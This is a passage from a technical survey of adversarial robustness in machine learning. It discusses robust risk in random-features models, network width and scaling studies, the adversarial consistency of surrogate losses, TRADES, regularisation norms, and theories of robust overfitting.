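R = τ² + ‖v − β‖₂² + 0.09 ‖θ‖₂²,

S² = ‖v‖₂² + ¼ ‖θ‖₂²,

robust risk = R + 2√(2/π) ε S √R + ε² S²,

where R is the standard risk. The last line is the formula from linear regression, with the slope S in place of the size of the weights.

Hassani and Javanmard plotted the robust risk against N/n with three examples per dimension (n/d = 3). Without an attack, the risk follows the usual double descent, peaking at N = n and reaching its lowest value as N/n goes to infinity. With noiseless labels and attack budgets up to 0.5, the minimum moves to a finite N/n above 1, after which more parameters raise the risk. The same happens with label noise of variance 0.5 and budgets up to 0.05.

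At budgets of 1 or more, the risk rises, peaks at some N/n above 1 and falls again, but it stays above 1 + τ², the risk of a model that predicts zero for every input. Even the best possible linear model improves little on predicting zero at such a budget. At ε = 1, its robust risk is 0.90 with noiseless labels, compared with 1 for predicting zero. With noise of variance 0.5, its advantage is below 0.1%.

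At a budget of 0.1, Hassani and Javanmard found a case where the risk rose with N/n over the whole plotted range, even with 100 or 1,000 examples per dimension.

### Smooth memorisation

The formulas also show why extra parameters harm robustness. A model can fit a training label by learning the true rule through its linear part, or by memorising the example through the curved remainders, which act like random noise and so form a distinctive pattern for each input. The table compares what each method requires to fit the signal, with 100 parameters per example and n/d = 3.

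| Way of fitting the signal | Squared length of θ | Squared slope S² |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the true rule | 0.013 | 1.00 |
| Memorise each example | 0.11 | 0.03 |

Ordinary gradient descent started from zero finds the θ with the smallest norm that fits the data, so it mostly learns the true rule. Adversarial training penalises the slope, so memorising incurs a much smaller penalty, because spreading each memorised label over very many units keeps the slope small.

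On a new input, the curved remainders form a new pattern, and the memorised labels contribute almost nothing. For any fixed positive budget, the penalty for memorising goes to zero as N/n grows. The linear part then shrinks to zero, and the robust risk approaches 1 + τ². At moderate N/n, memorising still requires a noticeable slope, which the attacker can exploit. This probably explains the peak and why it moves to larger N/n as the budget grows.

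The memorising model is the kind of smooth fit that the law of robustness describes. Inputs here have length √d instead of 1, so the law's bound on the slope becomes √(n/N), up to constants. Memorising every label takes a slope of about 1.7 √(1 + τ²) √(n/N), which is of the same order. More parameters allow a smoother fit, but a smooth fit can be as useless on new data as the bump model. Hassani and Javanmard point out that a model with too few parameters to fit its training data can still have a small Lipschitz constant, and that it isn't clear why fitting the data exactly would help.

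Other models may avoid this harm. In this one, the first layer is fixed, the true rule is linear, and the attack is the only penalty. A penalty on the length of θ would favour the true rule over memorisation, as the table shows.

### Width in trained networks

Experiments with real networks are more favourable to large models, provided that the training method changes with size. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, trained 34-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 with layers of one, five or ten times the basic width. The widest had roughly 100 times as many parameters as the narrowest. They used TRADES, which adds a penalty, weighted by λ, for predictions that change under attack.

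Wu and colleagues measured standard accuracy, robust accuracy and stability, which is the share of images whose predicted label stays the same under attack, whether or not that label is correct. The attack could change each colour value by up to 8/255.

| Width | Standard accuracy, λ = 6 | Stability, λ = 6 | Robust accuracy, λ = 6 | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% | 48.01% (λ = 9) |
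| 5 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% | 55.61% (λ = 12) |
| 10 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% | 56.43% (λ = 18) |

At λ = 6, the value from the original TRADES paper, the widest network was slightly less robust than the middle one. Widening the network had made it more accurate but less stable. A larger λ restored some stability and made the widest network the most robust. Researchers had been choosing λ on small networks and reusing it on wide ones, which could make width look less useful than it was.

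Plain adversarial training showed the same pattern. Robust accuracy was 50.87% at width 5 and 50.12% at width 10, but doubling the weight on the increase in loss under attack raised the widest network's robust accuracy to 55.78%. Width also helped against the Carlini–Wagner attack, although the 2019 experiments had found no benefit. With λ adjusted to the width, accuracy under that attack rose from 44.95% at width 1 to 54.57% at width 10.

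Wu and colleagues explain the loss of stability with a theorem about very wide networks whose weights stay close to their starting values. In the theorem, the upper bound on the local slope grows with the square root of the width. Their measurements are better evidence that the slope itself grows, because an upper bound can grow even when the slope doesn't. During training, wider networks had steeper slopes around the training images.

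Hassani and Javanmard regard these results as consistent with theirs, and the loss of stability at a fixed λ does fit. But the best robust accuracy in the table still rises with width, mostly between widths 1 and 5. The random-features curves don't predict this rise. One likely reason is that training adjusts every layer of these networks, so extra units can learn useful features instead of only memorising examples.

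### Scaling parameters and data together

In the width experiments, the number of images stayed fixed. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, varied the data as well. They adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, which image generators had produced to resemble CIFAR-10. They then fitted the test loss under attack with

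loss = A/N^a + B/n^b + E,

where E is the loss that remains with unlimited parameters and data, and where E and B also depend on the quality of the synthetic images.

In this formula, more parameters always help, but the gain shrinks towards zero unless the data grow too. With good synthetic images, the best use of a larger computing budget is to increase N and n at nearly the same rate, which keeps N/n roughly constant. With poor images, extra data help less, so more of the budget should go into parameters.

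Earlier record models were too large for the compute used to train them. With the same compute as one such model, which had 267 million parameters, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a 79-million-parameter model on more images. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 71.59%, about one percentage point higher than the earlier model's, measured with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Their largest run, the record in 2024, reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% standard accuracy.

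The largest network had about one parameter per training image, judging by the sizes of similar networks. It also saw each synthetic image only once or twice, which leaves little opportunity to memorise labels. The law of robustness, which applies to models that fit noise, therefore has little bearing on it. The scaling results also don't conflict with the harm that Hassani and Javanmard found, which came from increasing N/n while n stayed fixed.

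According to the fitted formula, robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with unlimited computing power and perfect synthetic images. This is partly because some attacks change what the picture shows. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 reviewed the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network had misclassified, and the researchers judged 727 of them no longer valid examples of their original class. Assuming that people would recognise all the images the network got right, average human accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%. The human figure is a rough estimate because it comes from only three people, all of whom worked on the study.

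Reaching human-level robustness by scaling alone would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. This estimate assumes the study's methods, so better training methods, architectures or image generators could reduce the computation needed.

Robust accuracy is much lower when there are more classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the top entry on the public leaderboard RobustBench is a 2023 network that used 50 million synthetic images. Its standard accuracy is 75.22% and its robust accuracy is 42.66%. Bartoldson and colleagues found the same architecture too large for its computing budget on CIFAR-10. The second entry adds a component to this network. It scored higher under AutoAttack, at 44.78%, but a different attack reduced its robust accuracy to 42.25%.

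## The choice of loss function and penalty

Adversarial training minimises a surrogate loss rather than robust error, the rate of misclassification under attack. Theory therefore has to establish whether minimising the surrogate under attack also minimises robust error when data is unlimited, and which surrogate gives the lowest robust error at a given budget and sampling ratio when data is limited. A loss can do well with unlimited data and badly with limited data, or the reverse.

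### Calibration and consistency

Consistency formalises the unlimited-data question. A surrogate loss is consistent if, for every distribution of inputs and labels, any sequence of score functions whose average loss approaches its lowest possible value also has a classification error that approaches its lowest possible value. The loss is adversarially consistent if the same is true of the worst-case loss and the robust error.

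Calibration is the same requirement at a single input. If an input has label +1 with probability η, the expected loss of a score f is ηL(f) + (1 − η)L(−f). The loss is calibrated if every score that nearly minimises this expected loss also nearly minimises the probability of a mistake at that input.

Without an attack, the best score at one input doesn't depend on the scores elsewhere, so the two properties coincide when the model can represent any function. A convex loss then has both exactly when it is differentiable at zero with a negative slope there, as the hinge and logistic losses are. If η = 0.6, the expected hinge loss is 1 − 0.2f for scores between −1 and 1. It is lowest at f = 1, which gives the more probable label.

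Under attack, the loss at an input depends on the model's scores at every point the attacker can reach from that input. Nearby inputs share some of these points, so the scores cannot be optimised separately for each input. Calibration is still necessary for consistency but no longer sufficient.

### Why convex losses can fail

*Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022) proves that no convex loss is adversarially calibrated, so none is adversarially consistent. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) gives a short counterexample. Inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, both labels are equally probable at every input, and the budget is 2, so the attacker can move any input to any other. The lowest possible robust error is 50%, which a classifier achieves by always giving the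 same label.

For a convex loss, ½L(f) + ½L(−f) is at least L(0), so a constant score of zero minimises the surrogate. It also minimises the robust error, provided that a score of zero always stands for the same label. Suppose instead that the score is +0.01 at one input and −0.01 everywhere else. The attacker can move every positive example to a negative score and every negative example to the single positive score, so the robust error is 100%. The worst-case loss is only L(−0.01), and it approaches the minimum, L(0), as the two scores approach zero.

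The table compares the hinge loss with a clipped version that never exceeds 1.

| Scores | Hinge loss under attack | Clipped hinge loss under attack | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 everywhere | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0 everywhere | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| +0.01 at one input, −0.01 elsewhere | 1.01 | 1.00 | 100% |

The hinge loss is almost the same in all three rows. The clipped loss is twice as high in the last row as in the first, so minimising it rules out the bad classifier.

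Some earlier papers counted a score of exactly zero as a mistake for both labels, which has caused confusion. Meunier and colleagues point out that under this convention convex losses fail even without an attack, because a zero score minimises the loss wherever the labels are equally probable. The example with scores of ±0.01 doesn't depend on this convention.

### Losses that are consistent for every distribution

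Frank and Niles-Weed found the exact condition for two classes and a model that can represent any measurable function. They assume that the loss is continuous, never negative, never increases with the margin, and tends to zero for large margins. Such a loss is adversarially consistent if and only if some score f satisfies

½L(f) + ½L(−f) < L(0).

When the labels are equally probable, a score near zero has a strictly higher expected loss than one that clearly favours either label. Scores that nearly minimise the loss therefore stay away from zero, where tiny changes flip the predicted label.

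The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^m) for margin m, isn't convex but still fails the condition, because the left side and L(0) are always both 0.5. Shifting the loss to 1/(1 + e^(m−1)) raises L(0) to 0.73, while the left side still falls towards 0.5 for large scores. Meunier and colleagues had proved that shifted losses of this kind are calibrated and conjectured that they are also consistent. The theorem confirms their conjecture.

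For the clipped hinge loss, Frank and Niles-Weed also proved that the gap between the robust error and its minimum is no larger than the gap between the surrogate loss and its minimum. A model whose surrogate loss is within 0.01 of the minimum therefore has a robust error within one percentage point of the minimum.

None of these losses is convex, so training a linear classifier with one of them can get stuck at a local minimum, and the exact formulas described earlier don't apply. The clipped hinge loss is also flat for badly misclassified examples, so they don't contribute to the gradient. Non-convexity is less of a drawback for neural networks, where the training problem isn't convex anyway.

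### When convex losses are safe

Classes rarely overlap as completely as in the counterexample. In *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, Frank (2024) showed that when the inputs have a probability density, a convex loss that decreases to zero is adversarially consistent for a given distribution exactly when the classifier with the lowest robust error is unique "up to degeneracy". This means that any relabelling of the region where two such classifiers disagree leaves the robust error unchanged. The counterexample does not meet this condition, because "always positive" and "always negative" are both optimal but most mixtures of them are not.

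For two one-dimensional Gaussian clouds with equal variance, the most robust classifier is unique if and only if the budget is less than half the distance between the means. With means of +1 and −1, the budget must be below 1, which is also the budget at which adversarial training with unlimited data began to return all-zero weights for the Gaussian mixture. If the clouds share a mean but differ in variance, the classifier is unique at every budget. Frank also describes a distribution for which uniqueness fails at every positive budget, even though the most accurate classifier is unique. No general method existed for checking uniqueness in more than one dimension.

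Convex losses are also safe when some classifier has zero robust error. Meunier and colleagues proved that any loss calibrated for ordinary classification is then adversarially consistent. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) suggested that uncalibrated losses might explain why neural networks are so much less accurate under attack. But as mentioned earlier, CIFAR-10 images from different classes lie much further apart than twice the usual budget. If new images are separated in the same way, a sufficiently flexible model could reach zero robust error by minimising a convex loss on unlimited data. Limited data, limited models and imperfect optimisation are therefore more likely explanations.

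Consistency alone does not determine how far the surrogate loss has to fall. Without an attack, a hinge loss within 0.01 of its minimum guarantees an error within one percentage point of the best. For the same guarantee, the logistic loss must be within about 0.00005 of its minimum. If the more probable label always has a probability of at least 60%, being within 0.0002 is enough.

In *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, Frank (2025) proved bounds of this type for adversarial training. For adversarially consistent losses, the excess robust error is at most proportional to the excess surrogate loss. The same is true of other common losses if one label stays clearly more probable than the other even after the best attack. A weaker, distribution-dependent bound covers convex losses whenever they are consistent. Frank left open whether any of these bounds could be tightened.

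For classification with more than two classes, *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) introduces smooth adversarial versions of a family of losses that includes the logistic loss. It proves bounds relating the excess loss of these versions to the excess robust error within a chosen class of models.

### What changes when the model is linear

Real models can't represent every function, and this restriction can also prevent a loss from being calibrated. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (Bao, Scott and Sugiyama, 2020) shows that no convex loss is calibrated for linear classifiers with weight vectors of length 1 under ℓ2 attacks. The attacker can lower every margin by exactly ε, so any score between −ε and ε counts as a mistake for both labels. When the labels are equally probable, a convex loss is lowest at a score of zero, in the middle of this range.

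In *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Awasthi and colleagues extend the negative result to neural networks. They prove a version for the worst-case convex losses used in adversarial training, which holds for any class of models that contains the zero function and can robustly classify each input as either label.

Bao and colleagues found an exception when no input has nearly balanced labels. The hinge loss is calibrated if the probability of the more likely label exceeds one half by some fixed amount, however small. The logistic loss needs a larger gap, because its best score is the logarithm of the odds, log(η/(1 − η)), which has to exceed the budget ε. At a budget of 0.1, one label must have a probability above 52.5% at every input. Gaussian clouds violate both conditions, since the label probability passes through one half at the boundary. The hinge loss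 still came close to the lowest robust error in a simulation with two such clouds, but it did worse after the researchers flipped labels on one side of the boundary. At a budget of 0.1, 10.4% of the points were then close enough to its boundary for an attacker to move them across, compared with 1.2% for a non-convex ramp loss, which falls in a straight line between two flat parts.

The original version of Bao and colleagues' paper also said that calibration implies consistency. Awasthi and colleagues disproved this, and Bao and colleagues withdrew the claim in a corrected version. No continuous margin-based loss, convex or not, is adversarially consistent for every distribution when the model must be a linear classifier with a weight vector of length 1. The proof starts with a linear rule and flips labels more often in some places than in others. The original rule remains the most robust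 linear classifier, but minimising the surrogate loss gives a different one. The positive theorem of Frank and Niles-Weed doesn't apply here because it lets the model be any function.

In a simulation with points on a circle and a budget of 0.71, the most robust linear classifier had an error of 50.0%. The hinge, logistic and ramp losses all led to nearly the same wrong direction and an error of about 52.6%, so the ramp loss, which is not convex, did no better than the other two.

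In a second simulation by Awasthi and colleagues, the positive points lie on a vertical line segment that runs upwards from (0.109, 0), and the negative points lie on one of the same length that runs downwards from (−0.109, 0). With a budget of 0.1, a classifier that uses only the horizontal coordinate makes no mistakes under attack, but the hinge, logistic, ramp and sigmoid losses gave robust errors of 7.0% to 7.8%.

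Much of this failure comes from fixing the length of the weights. No margin can then exceed 1, so the hinge loss never reaches its flat part, and minimising it amounts to averaging the examples. This average lies mostly along the vertical coordinate, where the examples are further from zero on average but some are very close to it. A ramp loss that became flat just beyond a margin of 0.1 gave zero robust error. Adversarial training with the hinge loss would also give zero robust error if the weights could grow. At a length of 112, the perfect classifier keeps every attacked margin above 1, so its training loss is zero. Any other weights with zero loss also classify every attacked point correctly.

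### Comparing losses on images

Bao and colleagues also compared four losses on MNIST, training linear classifiers to tell the digit 0 from each of the other nine digits. They shifted every loss by 0.5, which for weights of length 1 is the same as training with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and tested with a budget of 0.1. The averages over the nine tasks are:

| Loss | Convex | Average robust error |
|---|---|---|
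| Ramp | no | 10.3% |
| Hinge | yes | 11.4% |
| Sigmoid | no | 13.0% |
| Logistic | yes | 28.6% |

The researchers concluded that non-convex losses work better, but their results don't closely match which losses are calibrated. The hinge loss beat the sigmoid loss on seven of the nine tasks, although of the two, only the sigmoid is calibrated. The ramp loss did best on average, but under the corrected theorem it is calibrated at this test budget only for shifts between 0.9 and 1.1. How a loss weights the examples in a finite sample may matter more here than whether it is calibrated.

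### TRADES and the boundary error

TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, changes how the attack enters the objective. It starts from the split of robust error into standard error and boundary error, which counts only the mistakes that an attack causes. The boundary error can't exceed the share of all inputs whose predicted label an attack can change, so

robust error ≤ standard error + P(an attack changes the predicted label).

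TRADES replaces each term on the right with something that gradient descent can minimise:

average of [ L(f(x), y) + λ · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε_train of D(f(x), f(x + δ)) ].

L is the ordinary loss on the unperturbed input, and D measures how much the attack changes the model's output. For neural networks, D is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted label probabilities before and after the attack. The weight λ sets the balance between accuracy and stability. Plain adversarial training has no such weight, because a single loss on the perturbed input serves both purposes. D doesn't depend on the true label, so it can be computed on unlabelled images.

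The inequality is loose because it counts changes to predictions that were already wrong. For the Gaussian mixture, a perfectly aligned classifier has a standard error of 15.9%. An ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.5 can change the predicted label of 24.2% of inputs, but this group includes inputs the classifier had already mislabelled, which make up 9.2% of all inputs. The boundary error is therefore 15.0% and the robust error 30.9%, compared with an upper bound of 40.0%.

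The usual version of TRADES also has the consistency problem. In the counterexample with equally probable labels, scores of +0.01 and −0.01 correspond to probabilities of 50.25% and 49.75%. The divergence between them is only about 0.00005 and the ordinary loss is almost at its minimum, yet an attacker can make every prediction wrong.

TRADES did better than plain adversarial training in experiments by Wu and colleagues, but much of the difference came from the weight on stability under attack. When they increased that weight in both methods, the gap in robust accuracy for their widest network shrank from about four percentage points to less than one.

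### The best loss for limited data

For linear classifiers in the proportional limit, the loss affects the error only through its Moreau envelope, which determines how training adjusts each margin. Taheri and colleagues end *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* by asking which loss gives the lowest robust error at a given budget and n/d, and how low that error can be. They note that researchers had used similar scalar equations to address such questions for ordinary training.

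The approach is to find a limit that the equations impose on every loss, and then a loss that reaches it. For the Gaussian mixture under ℓ2 attacks, the robust error depends only on the cosine c between the weights and the class mean. The three equations given earlier fix the averages of A, AG and A², where A is the adjustment to a training margin and G is a standard Gaussian variable. For any such A,

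E[A²] ≥ E[A]² + E[AG]².

Substituting the three averages removes the loss from the problem and leaves

(1 − c²) · n/d ≥ c² + (1 − ε_train c)².

No convex loss can exceed this bound on the cosine, as long as training has a finite solution and there is no ridge penalty. The two sides are equal only if A is a linear function of G, as it is under squared loss. Without an attack, least squares is therefore the best loss for this mixture whenever the data aren't separable, with a cosine of √((n/d − 1)/(n/d + 1)). At five examples per dimension, its standard error is 20.7%, compared with 22.8% for the hinge loss, but it rises to 50% at n = d.

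Under attack, squared loss no longer reaches the limit, because the worst perturbation can push a prediction in either direction. But the inequality still shows how much a better decreasing loss could improve on the hinge loss. The table uses n/d = 5 and a test budget of 0.5.

| Training budget | Cosine, hinge loss | Upper limit on cosine | Robust error, hinge loss | Lower limit on robust error |
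|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 35.6% | 35.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 34.1% | 34.0% |

The choice of loss matters less as the training budget grows, because training then approaches a simple average of the examples. A strong ridge penalty has the same effect. For this kind of data, raising the training budget from 0.5 to 1.0 would help more than replacing the hinge loss with the best possible alternative.

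This calculation doesn't settle the question for other problems. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the robust error also depends on the ℓ1 norm of the weights, so the loss with the largest cosine may not be the most robust. In the generalised linear model, the label depends on the input's distance from the boundary, and the adjustments follow different equations.

### Which norm to penalise

A penalty on the weights can use any norm. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri recommended the dual of the attack norm, which is ℓ1 for ℓ∞ attacks, based on their error bounds. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* examines this advice using exact formulas instead of bounds, for different combinations of attack and penalty norms. It assumes independent Gaussian inputs and labels from a noisy linear rule. When data is scarce, the choice of penalty matters more as the attack grows, and penalising the dual norm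 can substantially improve both accuracy and robustness.

The simplified ℓ∞ problem used earlier, with a linear loss and a limit on the ℓ2 norm of the weights, shows why. Adversarial training there averages the examples and soft-thresholds the result at ε_train. Adding an ℓ1 penalty of strength λ raises the threshold to ε_train + λ. Since the best threshold is ε_test(1 + d/n), an engineer who trains with the test budget should choose

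λ = ε_test · d/n.

The best penalty is proportional to the budget and inversely proportional to the amount of data per dimension. The following errors are for a class mean with Gaussian entries and equal training and test budgets.

| n/d | Budget | Robust error, no ℓ1 penalty | Robust error, best ℓ1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 36.0% | 35.4% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 44.1% | 42.1% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 27.3% | 27.3% |
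| 10 | 0.9 | 34.7% | 34.7% |

With one example per dimension, the penalty lowers the error by 0.6 percentage points at the smaller budget and 2.0 at the larger one. With ten examples per dimension, it makes almost no difference. In this problem, a larger training budget would have exactly the same effect as the penalty. With the hinge or logistic loss, a larger budget and the penalty aren't interchangeable, because the attack term is inside the loss and the penalty is outside it.

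The same principle also applies to attacks that are stronger in some directions than in others. If the attacker can change one input ten times as much as the rest, the dual norm multiplies that input's weight by ten before measuring the length of the weight vector. A penalty in this norm therefore discourages the model from relying on that input.

Training can also favour small weights in a particular norm without an explicit penalty. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* points out that running gradient descent on an unpenalised loss corresponds to a ridge penalty that weakens as training continues. Related optimisation methods correspond to penalties in other norms, so choosing an optimiser and a stopping time also means choosing a penalty.

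## What gradient training adds: robust overfitting and neural networks

The exact formulas describe the weights that minimise the adversarial training objective. In practice, engineers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each small batch of examples, and they have to decide when to stop. The stopping time may make little difference for a linear model with a convex loss, because SGD with a shrinking learning rate approaches the minimum that the formulas describe. For a neural network, it can matter as much as the training method.

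### Robust overfitting

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) tracked the robust error of adversarially trained image classifiers throughout training. On CIFAR-10, they cut the learning rate after 100 and 150 epochs (passes through the training set). Robust test error dropped to 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the robust training loss kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on four datasets.

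| Dataset | Attack | Budget | Lowest robust error | Final robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| SVHN | ℓ2 | 128/255 | 25.2% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2 | 128/255 | 56.8% | 62.5% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |
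| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 76/255 | 63.0% | 94.8% |

The paper's text gives the last budget as 128/255 instead of 76/255. The ImageNet figures come from continuing to train published networks.

The lowest errors in the table are slightly optimistic because Rice and colleagues used the test set to choose when to stop training. Using held-out training images instead works almost as well. When they set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and used the error on those to decide when to stop, a smaller network reached a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% at the best stopping point on the test set.

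Early stopping also changed the comparison between training methods. TRADES originally achieved a robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which researchers had regarded as a substantial improvement over plain adversarial training, but that result also relied on stopping early. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%. Plain adversarial training of the same architecture, stopped at its best point, reached 42.3% under the same attack. A comparison of two losses can therefore be misleading if only one of the training runs stops at a good point.

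Other remedies were less effective. At the end of training, robust error was 55.2% with the best ℓ2 penalty, 53.0% with the best ℓ1 penalty, 48.8% with cutout, which blanks out part of each image, and 49.1% with mixup, which blends pairs of images. In the linear classifiers that Donhauser and colleagues studied, a ridge penalty and early stopping gave similar benefits, but in these networks a penalty strong enough to prevent the overfitting also kept the network from learning well.

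Adding data helped more. With 500,000 extra images labelled by an ordinary classifier, robust error fluctuated around 47.1% late in training instead of rising steadily. Its lowest value, 40.2%, was the only clear improvement on early stopping alone.

Rice and colleagues also varied the width of the network. Robust error followed a double-descent curve as width increased, and the widest networks had the lowest error both at their best point in training and at the end. But at every width, the final error was well above the lowest error reached during training. Adding parameters and training for longer both help a network fit its training data, yet they had opposite effects on robust error. A theory that describes a network only by its ratio of parameters to examples can't capture this difference.

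### Stability and the direction of the attack

One explanation of robust overfitting uses uniform stability, which measures how much a trained model depends on any single training example. Suppose the same algorithm runs on any two training sets that differ in one example. If the expected losses of the two models always differ by at most ε on every input, the expected gap between training and test loss is also at most ε. Hardt, Recht and Singer proved this in 2016 and showed that SGD is stable when the gradient of the loss changes smoothly with the weights.

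The gradient of the adversarial loss can jump even if the original loss is smooth. In linear regression, an ℓ2 attacker reverses the direction of its push when the prediction error changes sign, and the gradient jumps by an amount proportional to ε. *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (2022) extends the stability argument to losses whose gradients have jumps of limited size.

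For a convex loss, the argument compares two runs of SGD that draw the same examples in the same order, apart from the one that differs. Let h be the learning rate, T the number of steps, G the steepest slope of the loss and J the largest jump in its gradient. If h is small enough, a step on a shared example moves the two sets of weights apart by at most hJ. A step on the differing example, which has probability 1/n, moves them apart by at most 2hG. After T steps, the expected gap between training and test loss is therefore at most

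G · T · h · (J + 2G/n).

The second term shrinks as the number of examples grows, but the first doesn't. With G = 1, J = 0.01, h = 0.01, 1,000 steps and 50,000 examples, the first term contributes 0.1 and the second 0.0004. An earlier bound had only the second term, so it didn't depend on the budget. The new bound grows with the training budget and training time, as robust overfitting does.

However, the bound doesn't explain the timing of the overfitting. Lowering the learning rate slows the bound's growth, but the overfitting on CIFAR-10 began soon after Rice and colleagues lowered the rate. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) also points out that uniform stability has to hold for every possible dataset, so it is the same whether or not the data are easy to classify robustly.

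The same framework suggests changes to the algorithm. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) looks for training methods that remain stable despite the jumps. *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training* (2024) analyses a method that uses less compute by updating the perturbations and weights at the same time, instead of completing the attack before each weight update. Its bounds suggest that this method may have a smaller gap between training and test error, but comparing two upper bounds doesn't prove it.

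Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, attribute robust overfitting to the way the attack is computed. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each step of projected gradient descent uses only the sign of the gradient. If the gradient at one pixel is +0.001 for one network and −0.001 for another, the gradients are nearly identical, but a step of 2/255 moves the pixel up for one network and down for the other, leaving the perturbed images 4/255 apart there. Small differences between networks thus become large differences between their next training examples. Tian and Mao's bound on the gap between training and test error depends on this amplification, which they call expansiveness.

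The sign function can't be the whole cause, because Rice and colleagues also found robust overfitting under ℓ2 attacks, which normally use the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length. In the doctoral thesis *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, Tian (2025) reports that a broader class of iterative attacks has similar problems.

The thesis also shows that the perturbed data become harder to learn from as adversarial training continues. Tian perturbed images with attacks on networks from different stages of that training, then trained new networks on these images in the ordinary way. New networks trained on images from later stages did worse on test images perturbed in the same way, and their performance fell closely in step with the growth of robust overfitting.

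Researchers still disagree about what causes robust overfitting. Tian notes that one group attributes it to fitting the examples with a large adversarial loss, and another to fitting those with a small one. Others blame sharp minima of the loss, or perturbations that make the original label wrong. The remedies based on these explanations each lower robust test error by only a few percentage points, which suggests there may be several causes.

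### The learning rate and the curvature of the loss

The stability bounds don't account for the drop in robust error just after the learning rate falls, or for the rise that follows. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, address both by following the random variation in the weights that SGD causes. They use a PAC-Bayesian bound, which applies to a probability distribution over models instead of a single one. Let Q be the distribution of the trained weights and P a distribution fixed before seeing the data. For a loss between 0 and C and any number β > 0, the expected robust loss on new data is, with probability at least 1 − p, at most

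(average robust training loss under Q) + KL(Q‖P)/β + βC²/(8n) + ln(1/p)/β,

where KL measures how far Q is from P.

Xu and Zhang assume that Q is Gaussian and approximate the training loss by a quadratic function around the current weights. The loss curves by a different amount λᵢ in each direction i of weight space, and the weights vary in that direction with variance σᵢ². This variation adds ½ Σ λᵢσᵢ² to the first term of the bound, because random movement is costly where the loss curves sharply. Once the variation has settled, it satisfies

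λᵢσᵢ² = h/(1 − κ) · γᵢ / (2 − hλᵢ/(1 + κ)),

where h is again the learning rate, γᵢ is the variance of the random error in the gradient, and κ is the momentum, which determines how much of the previous step carries over into the next.

The formula requires λᵢ to stay below 2(1 + κ)/h. With the usual momentum of 0.9, this limit is 38 at a learning rate of 0.1, 380 at 0.01 and 3,800 at 0.001. A high learning rate therefore keeps training out of sharply curved regions. Xu and Zhang also prove that, under ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks, the adversarial training loss can't become very low unless the curvature is large in some directions.

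Together, these results suggest the following sequence. When the learning rate falls tenfold, the curvature and gradient noise hardly change at first, so the variance term also falls about tenfold and robust test error drops. The lower rate then lets training enter more sharply curved regions, which reduces the training loss further. As curvature and gradient noise grow, the variance term and robust test error rise again.

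Measurements on an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 fit this sequence. Between epochs 100 and 150, at a learning rate of 0.01, the largest curvatures roughly quadrupled and the gradient noise doubled. In ordinary training, both fell almost to zero when the learning rate reached 0.001. Adversarial weight perturbation, a method that also perturbs the weights during training to find flatter regions, kept both low and reduced overfitting. But its training loss stayed high, so Xu and Zhang suspect it penalises curvature too strongly.

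The measurements support the mechanism but don't test the whole bound, because Xu and Zhang estimated at most 20 directions out of millions and left out several terms. By the formula for settled variation, even if the noise doubled and the curvature quadrupled, the variance term would be at most a fifth of what it was before the learning rate fell. The term rises when robust error does, but it doesn't predict how high the error will go.

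*Enhance Diffusion to Improve Robust Generalization* (2023), an earlier PAC-Bayesian analysis, also involves the learning rate. It approximates adversarial training by a continuous random process and finds that robust generalisation improves as the ratio of the learning rate to the batch size increases. Neither analysis gives a formula for robust error as a function of budget, width or loss.

### The whole training path of a linear model

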